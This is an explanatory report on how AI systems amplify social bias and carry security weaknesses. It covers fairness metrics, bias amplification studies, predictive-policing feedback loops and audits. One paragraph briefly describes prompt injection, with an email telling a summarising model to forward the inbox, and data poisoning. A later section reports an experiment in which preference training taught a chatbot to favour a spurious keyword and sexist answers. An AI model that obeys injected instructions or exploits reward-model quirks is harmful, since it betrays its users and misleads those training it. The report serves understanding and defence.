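# How AI Systems Amplify Bias and Introduce Security Weaknesses, and Whether Monitoring, Retraining and Audits Catch Them

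## What are bias and vulnerability in an AI system, and what counts as a check?

Bias in an AI system is a systematic difference in how the system treats social groups, such as men and women, or Black and white applicants for the same job. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. Employers now screen applicants with AI, courts consult risk scores, and programmers have AI write their code, so both faults matter in practice. Both can go unnoticed for a long time because a system with either fault may still do its task well. Organisations try to deal with them through human review, monitoring, retraining and audits.

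### From examples to decisions

In the US Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), several federal agencies used the term "automated systems" for software, including AI, that automates workflows or helps people complete tasks and make decisions. Many such systems find patterns in a large body of data and apply them to new cases. The model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, holds these patterns. To train it, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with a recorded answer, then runs a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the model's answers come close to the recorded ones. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. A model could do well in training by memorising the examples, so the developer keeps some back and afterwards counts how often the model gets these held-out examples right. If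 the score is good enough, the model goes into use on cases where nobody knows the answer yet.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from pymetrics, a company whose models screened job applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each new applicant between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 meant "recommend", and a score below it meant "do not recommend".

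A model can in effect make a decision even when a person is officially responsible for it. The employer still had the final say here, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for people to read. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to a rejection, and about 42% of applications received that recommendation.

A model that writes software is trained in much the same way. Its examples are very large amounts of text, including program code, and the "recorded answer" at each point is whatever came next in the text. When a programmer asks for software, the trained model produces the code bit by bit. The programmer may read it line by line, skim it, or just run it to see whether it works.

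### Selection rates

The simplest way to measure bias is to compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the system recommends or advances. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a post, and the system advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the rates are 50% and 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For the women, this is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

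US regulators set their threshold at that point. Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidelines that date from 1978, the federal agency for employment discrimination, the EEOC (2024), generally regards a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intention. The system just passes if it advances 40 women and fails if it advances 39. The rule's legal status is now uncertain. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC has proposed rescinding them, as Maurer reported in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026). The ratio is also used outside US law, and *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes it as a general convention across fairness research.

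The ratio has an obvious weakness, which is that luck can move it. Hence the companion test, a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

$s_1$ and $s_2$ are the higher and lower selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the respective numbers of applicants, and $\hat{p}$ is the share of applicants advanced from both groups combined. If the system treated the groups alike, z would be more than 1.96 from zero only about one time in twenty, so analysts use 1.96 as the threshold for statistical significance.

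In the example, $\hat{p}$ is 90/200, or 0.45, and z is 1.42, well short of the threshold. Chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. With the same two rates, and so the same ratio of 0.8, z would be 2.01 for 200 applicants in each group and about 4.5 for 1,000 in each.

The ratio of selection rates is least reliable for small groups. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply, and 5 men and 3 women advance. The ratio is 0.6, well below 0.8, but z is only 0.91, and one more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.8. Under the EEOC guidelines, a large gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers, while a gap that passes the 0.8 rule of thumb may count if it is statistically and practically significant. Bommasani and colleagues counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they left out positions where fewer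 than 30 applicants had stated their race. Any bias in those positions is therefore not counted.

The result also depends on which applicants are counted together. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the threshold for adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 136 of the 772 with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. A test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate will flag some positions by chance when repeated hundreds of times, so they corrected for repeated testing. This lowered the share from 17.6% to 10.6%, still a good many positions for a vendor whose overall figures pass. They compare this to a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, where the overall rates for men and women could still match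 perfectly.

### Error rates, and why the measures conflict

Selection rates don't measure whether the system's decisions were correct, so analysts compare error rates by group. For example, if a system labels criminal defendants high-risk or low-risk, its false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders it labelled high-risk. Its false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it labelled low-risk.

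The best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) reports that the false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, while the false negative rate was 28.0% for Black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants. Northpointe answered that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. Statisticians call this proportion the positive predictive value (PPV).

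Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of fairness cannot hold together when the groups' base rates differ, the base rate being the share of a group that actually reoffends. The proof is short. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The reoffenders correctly labelled high-risk make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. For every such person there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly labelled high-risk. Divide by the share who did not reoffend, 1 − p, and the result is

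$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

In the data that Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a score had a PPV of 65% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. The formula then gives false positive rates of 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. This gap appears even if nobody builds prejudice into the score. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score makes no mistakes.

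Other pairs of measures also conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) describes a result by Barocas and colleagues that any two of these three measures are incompatible in general: equal selection rates, equal error rates, and calibration, which requires that a given score mean the same probability in every group.

A developer can make groups more equal on one measure by making them less equal on another. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With the same cut-off for everybody, the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%. A lower cut-off for the second group made the error rates nearly equal, but that group's positive predictive value (PPV) fell from 68.5% to 53.9%, meaning a high-risk label was less likely to be correct for its members. Overall accuracy also fell, from 75.1% to 72.9%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what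 the label leads to, since a wrongly high score does less harm if it triggers a second look than if it keeps a person in jail.

The proof takes people's behaviour as fixed, so the conflict may be avoidable if behaviour can change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show that an institution could remove the conflict by adjusting its penalties or rewards until the groups behaved alike. But the same decision might then have to carry different consequences for different groups, which many people would also call unfair. In practice, the claim that a system is unbiased is incomplete until someone names the measure.

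Calculating error rates also requires a record of what really happened, and often there isn't a good one. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so selection rates are easier to measure in hiring. In criminal justice, the record usually shows re-arrests, and Darapaneni and colleagues point out that re-arrest measures policing as much as offending.

### Two places for a vulnerability

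CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a page from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy here means the owner's rules about who may do what. Including implicit policies matters because few companies write down obvious rules, such as one barring strangers from reading the payroll. The causes CERT/CC lists include coding mistakes, configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. Several of the definitions collected under NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, also cover weaknesses that somebody triggers by accident, so a vulnerability can cause harm without an attacker.

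A vulnerability can be in the code that an AI model writes. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that looks up a customer by name, and the model writes a database query that pastes in whatever the visitor types. A visitor could then type the right fragment of database language instead of a name and get every customer's record. This is an ordinary software flaw that a person could also have written. Someone can find it by reading the code and fix the line, even if the model that wrote it is no longer in use.

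A vulnerability can also sit in the model itself when the model is part of a larger system. For example, an email program might use a model to summarise incoming messages and send replies. An outsider could send a message containing an instruction to forward the inbox, and the model might follow it. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly follows instructions contained in the material it reads. An attacker can also plant material in the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning. Both attacks can work even if the program has no faulty line for a programmer to correct, because the weakness is in how the model responds to its input.

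### Why a good score can hide both faults

Bias and vulnerabilities have different causes, and different specialists usually study them. This report covers both because the usual test of a model, its score on held-out examples, can miss either one.

Part of the reason is averaging. If a model errs on 5% of 900 people in one group and on 30% of 100 people in another, its overall accuracy is 92.5%, which would satisfy many buyers. A deeper problem is that the held-out examples come from the same record as the training examples. Darapaneni and colleagues recount how Amazon built a tool between 2014 and 2017 to rate résumés for technical jobs. Amazon trained it on ten years of its own hiring, a record of men getting the jobs, and the tool learned to associate the word "women's" with rejection. Held-out résumés from those years would have confirmed the pattern, since the same hiring decisions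 supplied the "right" answers. Removing the gendered words did not help, because the model used other proxies, inputs that carry information about group membership even when the group itself isn't recorded. Amazon abandoned the project. A model can even widen a gap already in its data, which researchers call bias amplification.

The customer look-up above returns the correct record for every real name, so it passes any test made of real names. To find the security flaw, a tester has to type what an attacker would type, and one such input is enough. Detecting bias takes many decisions, because a single rejected applicant proves very little and the pattern appears only when someone sorts the decisions by group. Each fault therefore needs its own test, and passing one test is no evidence about the other fault.

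### The four checks

In human review, a person checks individual outputs, usually before they take effect. For example, a recruiter looks over a recommendation, or a programmer reads code the model wrote before adding it to a product.

An audit examines a system against stated criteria at one point in time, before or after release. Either the developer or an outsider can carry it out. Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system for as long as it is in use. Computing a vendor's impact ratios once from last year's records would be an audit, and computing them every month would be monitoring. The reason to repeat the measurement is drift, a change over time in a system's inputs, outcomes or performance. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, advises teams to watch for new groups of users whom a system may treat differently. It also advises them to assess the whole decision process, including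 the people in it, because even an algorithm judged fair can do harm when people act on its output.

Retraining means fitting all or part of the model again on new or corrected data. It usually happens after release, either on a schedule or because another check has found a problem. It is really a repair, and it changes only the model. If a code-writing model often produces unsafe database queries, retraining may change the code it writes later, but unsafe queries already running in a product stay there until a programmer fixes them.

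## Can a model be more biased than the data it learned from?

It can, though it often isn't. A model reproduces a bias when the gap between groups in its outputs matches the gap in its training data. It amplifies the bias when its own gap is larger, and dampens it when its own gap is smaller. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rates at which some outcome occurs for two groups in the data, where A is the group with the higher rate, and put a hat on the same rates in the model's outputs. Then

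$$\text{amplification} = (\hat{r}_A-\hat{r}_B)-(r_A-r_B)$$

Suppose a bank's staff approved 70% of men's loan applications and 60% of women's, and the bank trains a model on those decisions. If the model also approves 70% and 60%, it is exactly as biased as the staff, and amplification is zero. If it approves 75% and 55%, the gap has grown from 10 points to 20, so amplification is 10 points.

### How a model turns 60% into 100%

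Ordinary training, which aims to get as many answers right as possible, can make a model more biased than its data even if nobody designs it to be.

Suppose a model must label the person in each of 100 cooking photographs "man" or "woman", and its only clue is that the person is cooking. Sixty of the photographs show women and 40 show men. If the model answered "woman" at random 60% of the time, it would correctly label 60% of the women and 40% of the men, or 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the images. If it labelled every image "woman", it would be right 60% of the time. Training favours the more accurate strategy, so a 60% share of women in the data becomes 100% in the outputs.

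Real photographs do contain clues to gender, and reliable enough clues prevent the amplification. If hair and clothing point to the right answer 80% of the time, the most accurate rule is to follow them. The model then labels 48 of the women and 8 of the men "woman", 56 images in all, which slightly reduces the skew. But if the clues are right only 55% of the time, the model is more accurate if it ignores them and labels every cook "woman", which is right 60% of the time. This kind of amplification requires both weak evidence about what the model has to predict and a correlation it can use instead.

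In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured how much image-labelling models of the time amplified the gender bias in their training data. One of their models identified the activity in a photograph and who was doing it. They trained it on a public collection of labelled photographs and measured the skew for the collection's 212 activities that people typically perform. Women were the cooks in 66% of the training images of cooking, and in 84% of the new images that the model labelled as cooking. The gap between women's and men's shares roughly doubled, from about 33 points to 68. Men made up 40.2% of the people serving in the training images but only 12.2% in the model's labels. For "tuning", men's share rose from 87.8% to 100%.

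On average, the share of the more common gender rose by 5.0 points across activities and by 3.6 points in a second task, recognising objects near people. The increase was largest for the activities and objects that were most skewed to begin with. But only 45.75% of activities showed any amplification, so it was not the usual result even in the study that made the subject well known. The evidence was also weak, because the model got the activity and participant right only about 24% of the time.

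Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change the trained model. Their program labels a batch of images, then compares men's share of each activity with their share in the training data. Where the two differ by more than 5 percentage points, it adds a small penalty to the overused label and labels the batch again, for up to 100 rounds. On test images, this cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, while accuracy fell by 0.13 and 0.02 percentage points. In the cooking example, using random guesses to reduce the share of women from 100% to 60% lowered accuracy by 8 points. The penalty reduces accuracy much less, presumably because it first changes the labels whose scores were nearly tied.

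The remedy needs many images at once, because a share can't be computed from a single image. It also aims only to match the skew already in the data, so even if it had worked perfectly, women would still have been the cooks in 66% of the images. Lowering that share would require another method, such as correcting the data and retraining the model.

### Proxies, and when a model uses them

The cooking model used an activity to guess a person's gender. Hiring and lending models usually do the reverse, using a person's group to predict an outcome. Suppose one racial group repaid fewer loans in a bank's records, and postcode is a good predictor of who belongs to that group. Training gives weight to postcode because this raises accuracy. The model then gives lower scores to everyone in postcodes where that group is common, including the many who would have repaid. Deleting the race column changes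 little, because postcode is a proxy for race.

Whether this amplifies the original gap depends largely on whether the group or the outcome is easier to recognise. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested this with artificial groups in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022). They randomly assigned half of the object types in a standard set of small photographs to a positive class and half to a negative one. Then they inverted some of the images, so that "inverted" and "not inverted" stood in for social groups. In one version they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. Inversion was unrelated to what an image showed, but it was easy to spot, and guessing from it alone would give the right class 80% of the time.

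When Hall and colleagues had models recognise objects and used image inversion to define the group, the models relied on inversion and amplified the bias. When they swapped the roles, so that the model had to recognise inversion and the object defined the group, the model dampened the bias early in training. In another test, they blended a picture that defined the group with one that defined the class, and varied the strength of each. The model dampened the bias while the group picture was faint, but amplification grew steadily once the group picture became more visible than the class picture.

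Amplification also varied over the course of training. It was strongest early on, when a model had learned to spot inversion and not much else. At that point the model did very well on images that fitted the correlation and very badly on the rest. Amplification declined as the model learned to recognise the objects themselves, then rose slightly near the end. A developer who stops training early to save money may therefore ship a more biased model.

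Amplification fell and then rose again as capacity grew, where capacity is roughly the size of a model and how freely it can fit its data. Small models amplified most, probably because they could learn only the easy signal. Hall and colleagues suggest that amplification rose again because large models have room to learn both signals and use the group to become more confident. Very small and very large training sets led to less amplification than those in between. In one comparison, the setting with the least amplification did not have the best accuracy, so a developer may have to choose between the two.

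These were two-class image tasks with made-up groups, so the exact curves may not carry over to a credit model. But Hall and colleagues found amplification mainly when the group was easy to recognize and the outcome was hard to predict, and that condition probably matters there too. A name, photograph or address often reveals gender or race quite well, while future job performance or reoffending is hard to predict from a file.

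### Too little data about one group

A model can also produce a gap between groups that doesn't exist in the data. Suppose a hospital has records for 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B, and 40% of each group has a certain disease. A blood marker above 10 indicates the disease in group A, but in group B any value above 7 does. A fifth of each group falls between 7 and 10. If the model must use one cut-off for everyone, a cut-off of 7 wrongly flags 190 healthy patients in group A, while a cut-off of 10 misses 10 sick patients in group B. The most accurate choice is 10. The model then flags 40% of group A and 20% of group B, a 20-point gap even though the disease is equally common in both groups. It misses half of group B's sick patients.

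Poor records can do similar damage even when a group has plenty of them. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk model that used patients' family history of disease. Medical records missed more of that history for Black patients, so a blank entry was weaker evidence of low risk for them than for others. Without race as an input, the model treated all blanks alike and underpredicted Black patients' risk. When the researchers added race, the share of Black patients in the riskier half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Other causes may have contributed, such as relevant facts missing from the model. Still, the case is evidence against the common assumption that leaving race out makes a model fairer.

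### Predicting the wrong thing

The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from US health care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used commercial algorithm that picked out patients with complex needs for extra help. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs and treated high cost as a sign of high need. Sicker people generally cost more, and *Digital health promotion* points out that financial data are easier to obtain, but spending also depends on access to care. Black patients had less access, so less money was spent on them at the same level of illness, and the algorithm gave them the same risk score as healthier white patients.

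Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. It also reports that a corrected version Obermeyer and colleagues developed was both fairer and more accurate.

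This bias may not count as amplification under the formula above, which compares a model with its recorded target and can't reveal a fault in the target itself. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the hospital spends $10,000 a year on one and $7,000 on the other. A model that predicts exactly those sums adds nothing to the gap in its data, so its amplification is zero. Measured against illness, however, the model has created a gap between two people who should have ranked equally. In this respect the health-care case is worse than the cooking case, because a developer could reduce amplification to zero and still send help to the wrong patients.

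### The COMPAS data again

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tested whether a model would amplify the bias in the COMPAS data that ProPublica published. They labeled 60,789 records as high or low risk based on their COMPAS scores, which run from 1 to 10, and trained a logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, to predict the label. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as everyone else to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They report the inverse ratio, which fell from 0.4821 to 0.3755, where 1 would mean equal rates. The gap between this ratio and 1 grew by 20.58%.

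The labels in this experiment are COMPAS's own scores, not records of who was arrested again, so it shows only that a standard model trained to copy COMPAS has a wider racial gap than COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai infer that COMPAS probably amplified the bias in its own database by at least as much, but their comparison doesn't test that. They also describe an earlier study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai of US mortgage applications, which gives better evidence on this point because the labels were lenders' real decisions. In that study, a standard model made the bias against Black applicants more than 13% worse.

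The result also depends on the choice of ratio. Suppose a risk score labels 40% of group A and 20% of group B high-risk, and a model trained on those labels gives that label to 30% and 12%. It is natural for both rates to drop, because high risk is the rarer label and a model that lacks evidence scores better by choosing the more common one, as it did with the cooks.

| Measure | Training data | Model's outputs | Result |
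|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in high-risk rates | 20 points | 18 points | Dampened |
| High-risk rate of A divided by that of B | 2.0 | 2.5 | Amplified |
| Impact ratio, counting "low-risk" as selected | 0.75 | 0.80 | Dampened |

All three rows describe the same decisions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's finding is the kind shown in the middle row, so it does not by itself show that the difference in rates grew. The difference is the relevant measure for someone who cares about how many more people from one group end up in jail. The ratio measures how concentrated the high-risk labels are in one group.

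### Image generators: same model, different settings

Image generators should be less prone to amplification, because developers train them to match the distribution of the training images. If women appear in 60% of the training images of cooking, a generator that had learned perfectly would draw women in 60% of its cooking pictures, not 100%. But the output also depends on how the operator runs the finished model.

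Most of these image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. The operator chooses the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. At each step the program makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then pushes the picture in the direction of the difference. A high guidance scale exaggerates whatever distinguishes the requested subject from pictures in general. If lawyers in the training images are more often men than other people are, a high scale can exaggerate that difference too.

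Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, changed only such settings, not the trained models. One model had learned from a collection of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. Its pictures were less skewed than the collection with low guidance and few steps, and more skewed with high guidance. They also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for a portrait photo of a lawyer. As they increased the number of steps, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which means women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. Image quality levelled off early, so adding steps beyond that point increased the skew without improving the pictures.

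Roos and colleagues don't call the lawyer result amplification, because they had no reliable figure for the share of men in the training data. Such a figure is hard to find. They describe earlier work by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared the gender ratio in Stable Diffusion's pictures with that in its training set. The training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and did not mention gender. When Seshadri and colleagues allowed for this mismatch, much, but not all, of the apparent amplification disappeared.

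### Chatbots: learning from preferences

Chatbots go through a further stage of training that can amplify a bias. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person or another model picks the best one. The developer trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each choice records which answer was best but not why, so if the best answers also tend to share some irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature.

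Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately created such a case by training a small language model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. When two answers were otherwise similar, the judge, a version of GPT-4, preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But it kept choosing the good answers, so the chosen answers in the preference data contained "AI" more often than the rejected ones. Before preference training, 19.4% of the model's answers contained "AI". Afterwards, nearly all did.

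No amplification occurred when answers with and without the word were about equally good, but even a slight difference in quality was enough to cause it. When Hahm and colleagues mixed skewed pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, the amplification was about as strong as with the original skewed data once those pairs made up just 5% of the dataset.

The 5% result concerns only a keyword, not a social group. Hahm and colleagues repeated the main experiment with answers that claimed one gender was superior. When they had the model write several answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the share of sexist answers also rose. In every main experiment, though, the researchers had themselves built the link between bias and quality into the model. It is still unknown whether ordinary training creates such links. It seems plausible, since fluent, well-organised text may come disproportionately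 from some groups of writers, but that is a guess.

### Do models only mirror society?

When people say that a biased model merely mirrors the society that produced its data, they are often right about where most of the gap comes from. In the COMPAS re-analysis, the shortfall from equal rates was 0.518 in the data and 0.625 in the model's output, so about 83% of it was there before the model was trained. (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put the data's share at 79% because they divided the increase by the gap in the data instead of the gap in the output.) Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the average amplification was small compared with the skew already in their images.

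The reply is wrong if it means that models add no bias of their own. The mortgage study, the research on image-labelling models and the controlled experiments all found wider gaps than those in the data. The causes are understood well enough that Hall and colleagues could switch the effect on and off.

The reply also depends on the data being a fair picture of society, which they may not be. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite survey figures in which Black people make up 29% of US drug arrests but an estimated 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. A court would be misled if it treated even a perfect prediction of arrests as a prediction of crime. The health-care algorithm had the same problem because it used spending as a measure of illness. If a system's decisions also affect the records used to train its successor, the data are no longer independent of the model.

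Models don't simply mirror their training data, so developers can't count on fixing the output by fixing the data. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in official US labour statistics. The developer must decide what share of the training images should show women. Using the official rate isn't enough, for the reasons above, and Biderman and colleagues report that no current training method reliably delivers a chosen share. The problem is harder still with language models, because each stage of training may amplify, preserve or dampen the bias from earlier stages. Developers have sometimes changed the prompts instead of the model. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", OpenAI quietly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts,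 which made the pictures more varied but didn't change the bias in the model.

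## What happens when a system learns from its own decisions?

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it lends wherever it expects at least 80% of borrowers to repay, and it has made ten loans in one town. 90% of the town's applicants would repay, but by bad luck three of the ten borrowers default. (With a 10% default rate, three or more out of ten will default about 7% of the time.) The lender's estimate falls to 70%, and it stops lending there. Retraining its model on newer data doesn't correct the estimate, because the newer data includes no loans from the town.

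The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the lender is too optimistic about a town, it makes loans there, sees the defaults and lowers its estimate. The system's decisions determine whose outcomes anyone sees, and this selective observation preserves estimates that are unfairly low while removing those that are too high. Employers have the same problem with the applicants they reject.

The lender's mistake stays the same size, but in policing such a mistake can grow. Officers discover crime where they patrol, so more patrols in an area produce more recorded incidents there. A forecasting program that counts incidents will then recommend more patrols. In this feedback loop, the system's outputs shape the data that later train or steer it.

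### One officer and two areas

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the simplest case of such a loop. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and the record holds only a count of incidents for each. Each day the officer visits one area, chosen at random in proportion to these counts. The officer finds an incident with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate and adds it to that area's count. The other area's count stays the same that day. These assumptions are generous to the police, since the officer has no prejudice and sees crime at its true rate in both areas.

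The process is equivalent to drawing balls from an urn that holds one red ball for each recorded incident in A and one black ball for each recorded incident in B. The colour of the ball drawn each day determines which area the officer goes to. The ball then goes back in the urn, and if the officer finds an incident, another ball of the same colour goes in with it.

Suppose the crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first incident is equally likely to fall in either area. If it falls in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next incident falls in A with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two incidents both fall in A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both fall in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. Likewise, after 100 incidents, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. A's share of the record eventually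 settles at a value that can be anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the two areas have the same amount of crime.

In general, if the urn starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose density at x is proportional to

$$x^{n_A-1}(1-x)^{n_B-1}$$

The long-run share of patrols sent to A averages $n_A/(n_A+n_B)$, which is A's share of the starting record. A longer record makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. Ensign and colleagues used past incident counts from Oakland, California, where the busiest neighbourhood had 609 incidents and another, chosen at random, had 7. Even if crime were equal in the two, the loop would permanently send almost 99% of patrols to the busiest neighbourhood.

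### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Let x be B's share of the record, and so the chance that the officer goes there. On days when the officer finds an incident, the probability that it is in B is

$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x+0.10(1-x)}$$

With equal starting counts, B's expected share of new incidents is 0.11/0.21, or about 52%, which matches its share of the crime. But each incident recorded in B raises the chance of a patrol there, so later counts reflect B's extra patrols as well as its extra crime. When B's share of the record is 52.4%, the formula gives it 54.8% of new incidents, and at 90% it gives 90.8%. The result is higher than the current share at every point between 0 and 100%, so B's share of the record tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% with probability 1. The share of patrols sent to B therefore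 approaches 100% too, although A has nearly as much crime.

The loop can take a very long time to reach its end state. If the counts start equal and follow their average path, the record has to grow by a factor of about 17 billion before B's share reaches 90%. The 10% and 11% example therefore proves that the loop leads to the wrong result, but getting there would take longer than any city will exist. A larger difference in crime shortens the wait, and discarding old records should too, since each new incident then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using estimated drug-use rates for Oakland's two busiest neighbourhoods, with each old incident having a 1% chance of being dropped from the record each day. The busier neighbourhood ended up with all of the patrols, although its share should have been 56.7% based on the crime rates.

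### What residents' reports change

Residents also report crimes, and they can do so whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues gave reported incidents a weight $w_r$ and discovered incidents a weight $w_d$, with the two adding up to 1. They assumed that residents report crime at its true rate. B's share then settles where its share of new incidents equals its share of old ones:

$$x=\frac{\lambda_B(w_r+w_d x)}{\lambda_B(w_r+w_d x)+\lambda_A(w_r+w_d(1-x))}$$

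Here $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the crime rates. Without reports, the only solutions are 0 and 1. With reports, there is a solution between 0 and 1 and the loop no longer runs away, but it still overshoots.

| Crime rates in A and B | Weight on discovered incidents | B's share of crime | B's share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 50% | 52.4% | 53.6% |
| 10% and 11% | 90% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
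| 10% and 20% | 50% | 66.7% | 73.2% |

When areas have similar crime rates and the program gives half the weight to reported incidents, the remaining error is small enough that most police chiefs would ignore it. The error grows when the program relies more on incidents that police discover, or when crime rates differ more between areas. Ensign and colleagues point out that a department has the most to gain from forecasts when areas differ.

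### Correcting the input

If the officer spends 90% of days in A and 10% in B, equal crime rates would produce nine times as many discoveries in A. Ensign and colleagues therefore discard each discovered incident with a probability equal to the share of patrols its area receives. Over 100 days with a crime rate of 10% in both areas, the officer finds about nine incidents in A and one in B. The program keeps 10% of the nine and 90% of the one, or an average of 0.9 from each area.

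The same cancellation works for any rates. If A receives a share y of patrols, an incident in A enters the record with probability $y\lambda_A(1-y)$ and an incident in B with probability $(1-y)\lambda_B y$. Both contain the factor y(1 − y), so new records arrive in the ratio of the true rates, $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$, and the urn settles at that ratio. Reports from residents need no thinning. Ensign and colleagues count those from the unpatrolled area at full weight, to make up for the incidents that patrols could not discover there.

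The correction discards about 82% of the discovered incidents in the example above, but a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial program in which each crime raises the predicted risk of more crime nearby, somewhat as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. They simulated a year of patrols 300 times, with the program relearning each day from the previous 180 days. Without the correction, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not settle at the true rates, but with it they stayed around those rates, though they were still noisy.

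### Does this happen in real policing?

The urn model assumes that crime rates stay fixed whatever the police do. If patrols deterred crime, incidents would fall where officers went and the loop would weaken. The model also assumes that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate, which is doubtful, as Ensign and colleagues acknowledge, because reporting varies by area and by type of crime. Where this assumption fails, their correction may fail too. The model's daily lottery gives every area some chance of a visit, but PredPol directs officers to the areas with the highest forecasts, so an area wrongly ranked low may get no patrol that could reveal the mistake.

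*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) notes that PredPol's data included incidents discovered by officers, the kind of data that drives the loop. It also relays a critic's explanation that the method suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and register a tremor wherever it happens.

Evidence from actual forecasts is harder to interpret. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that US crime predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. This pattern could come from a feedback loop, a skewed starting record, uneven reporting or a real difference in crime, and comparing neighbourhoods can't separate these causes. Predictions that became more concentrated over time while independent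 measures of crime stayed level would be better evidence of a loop.

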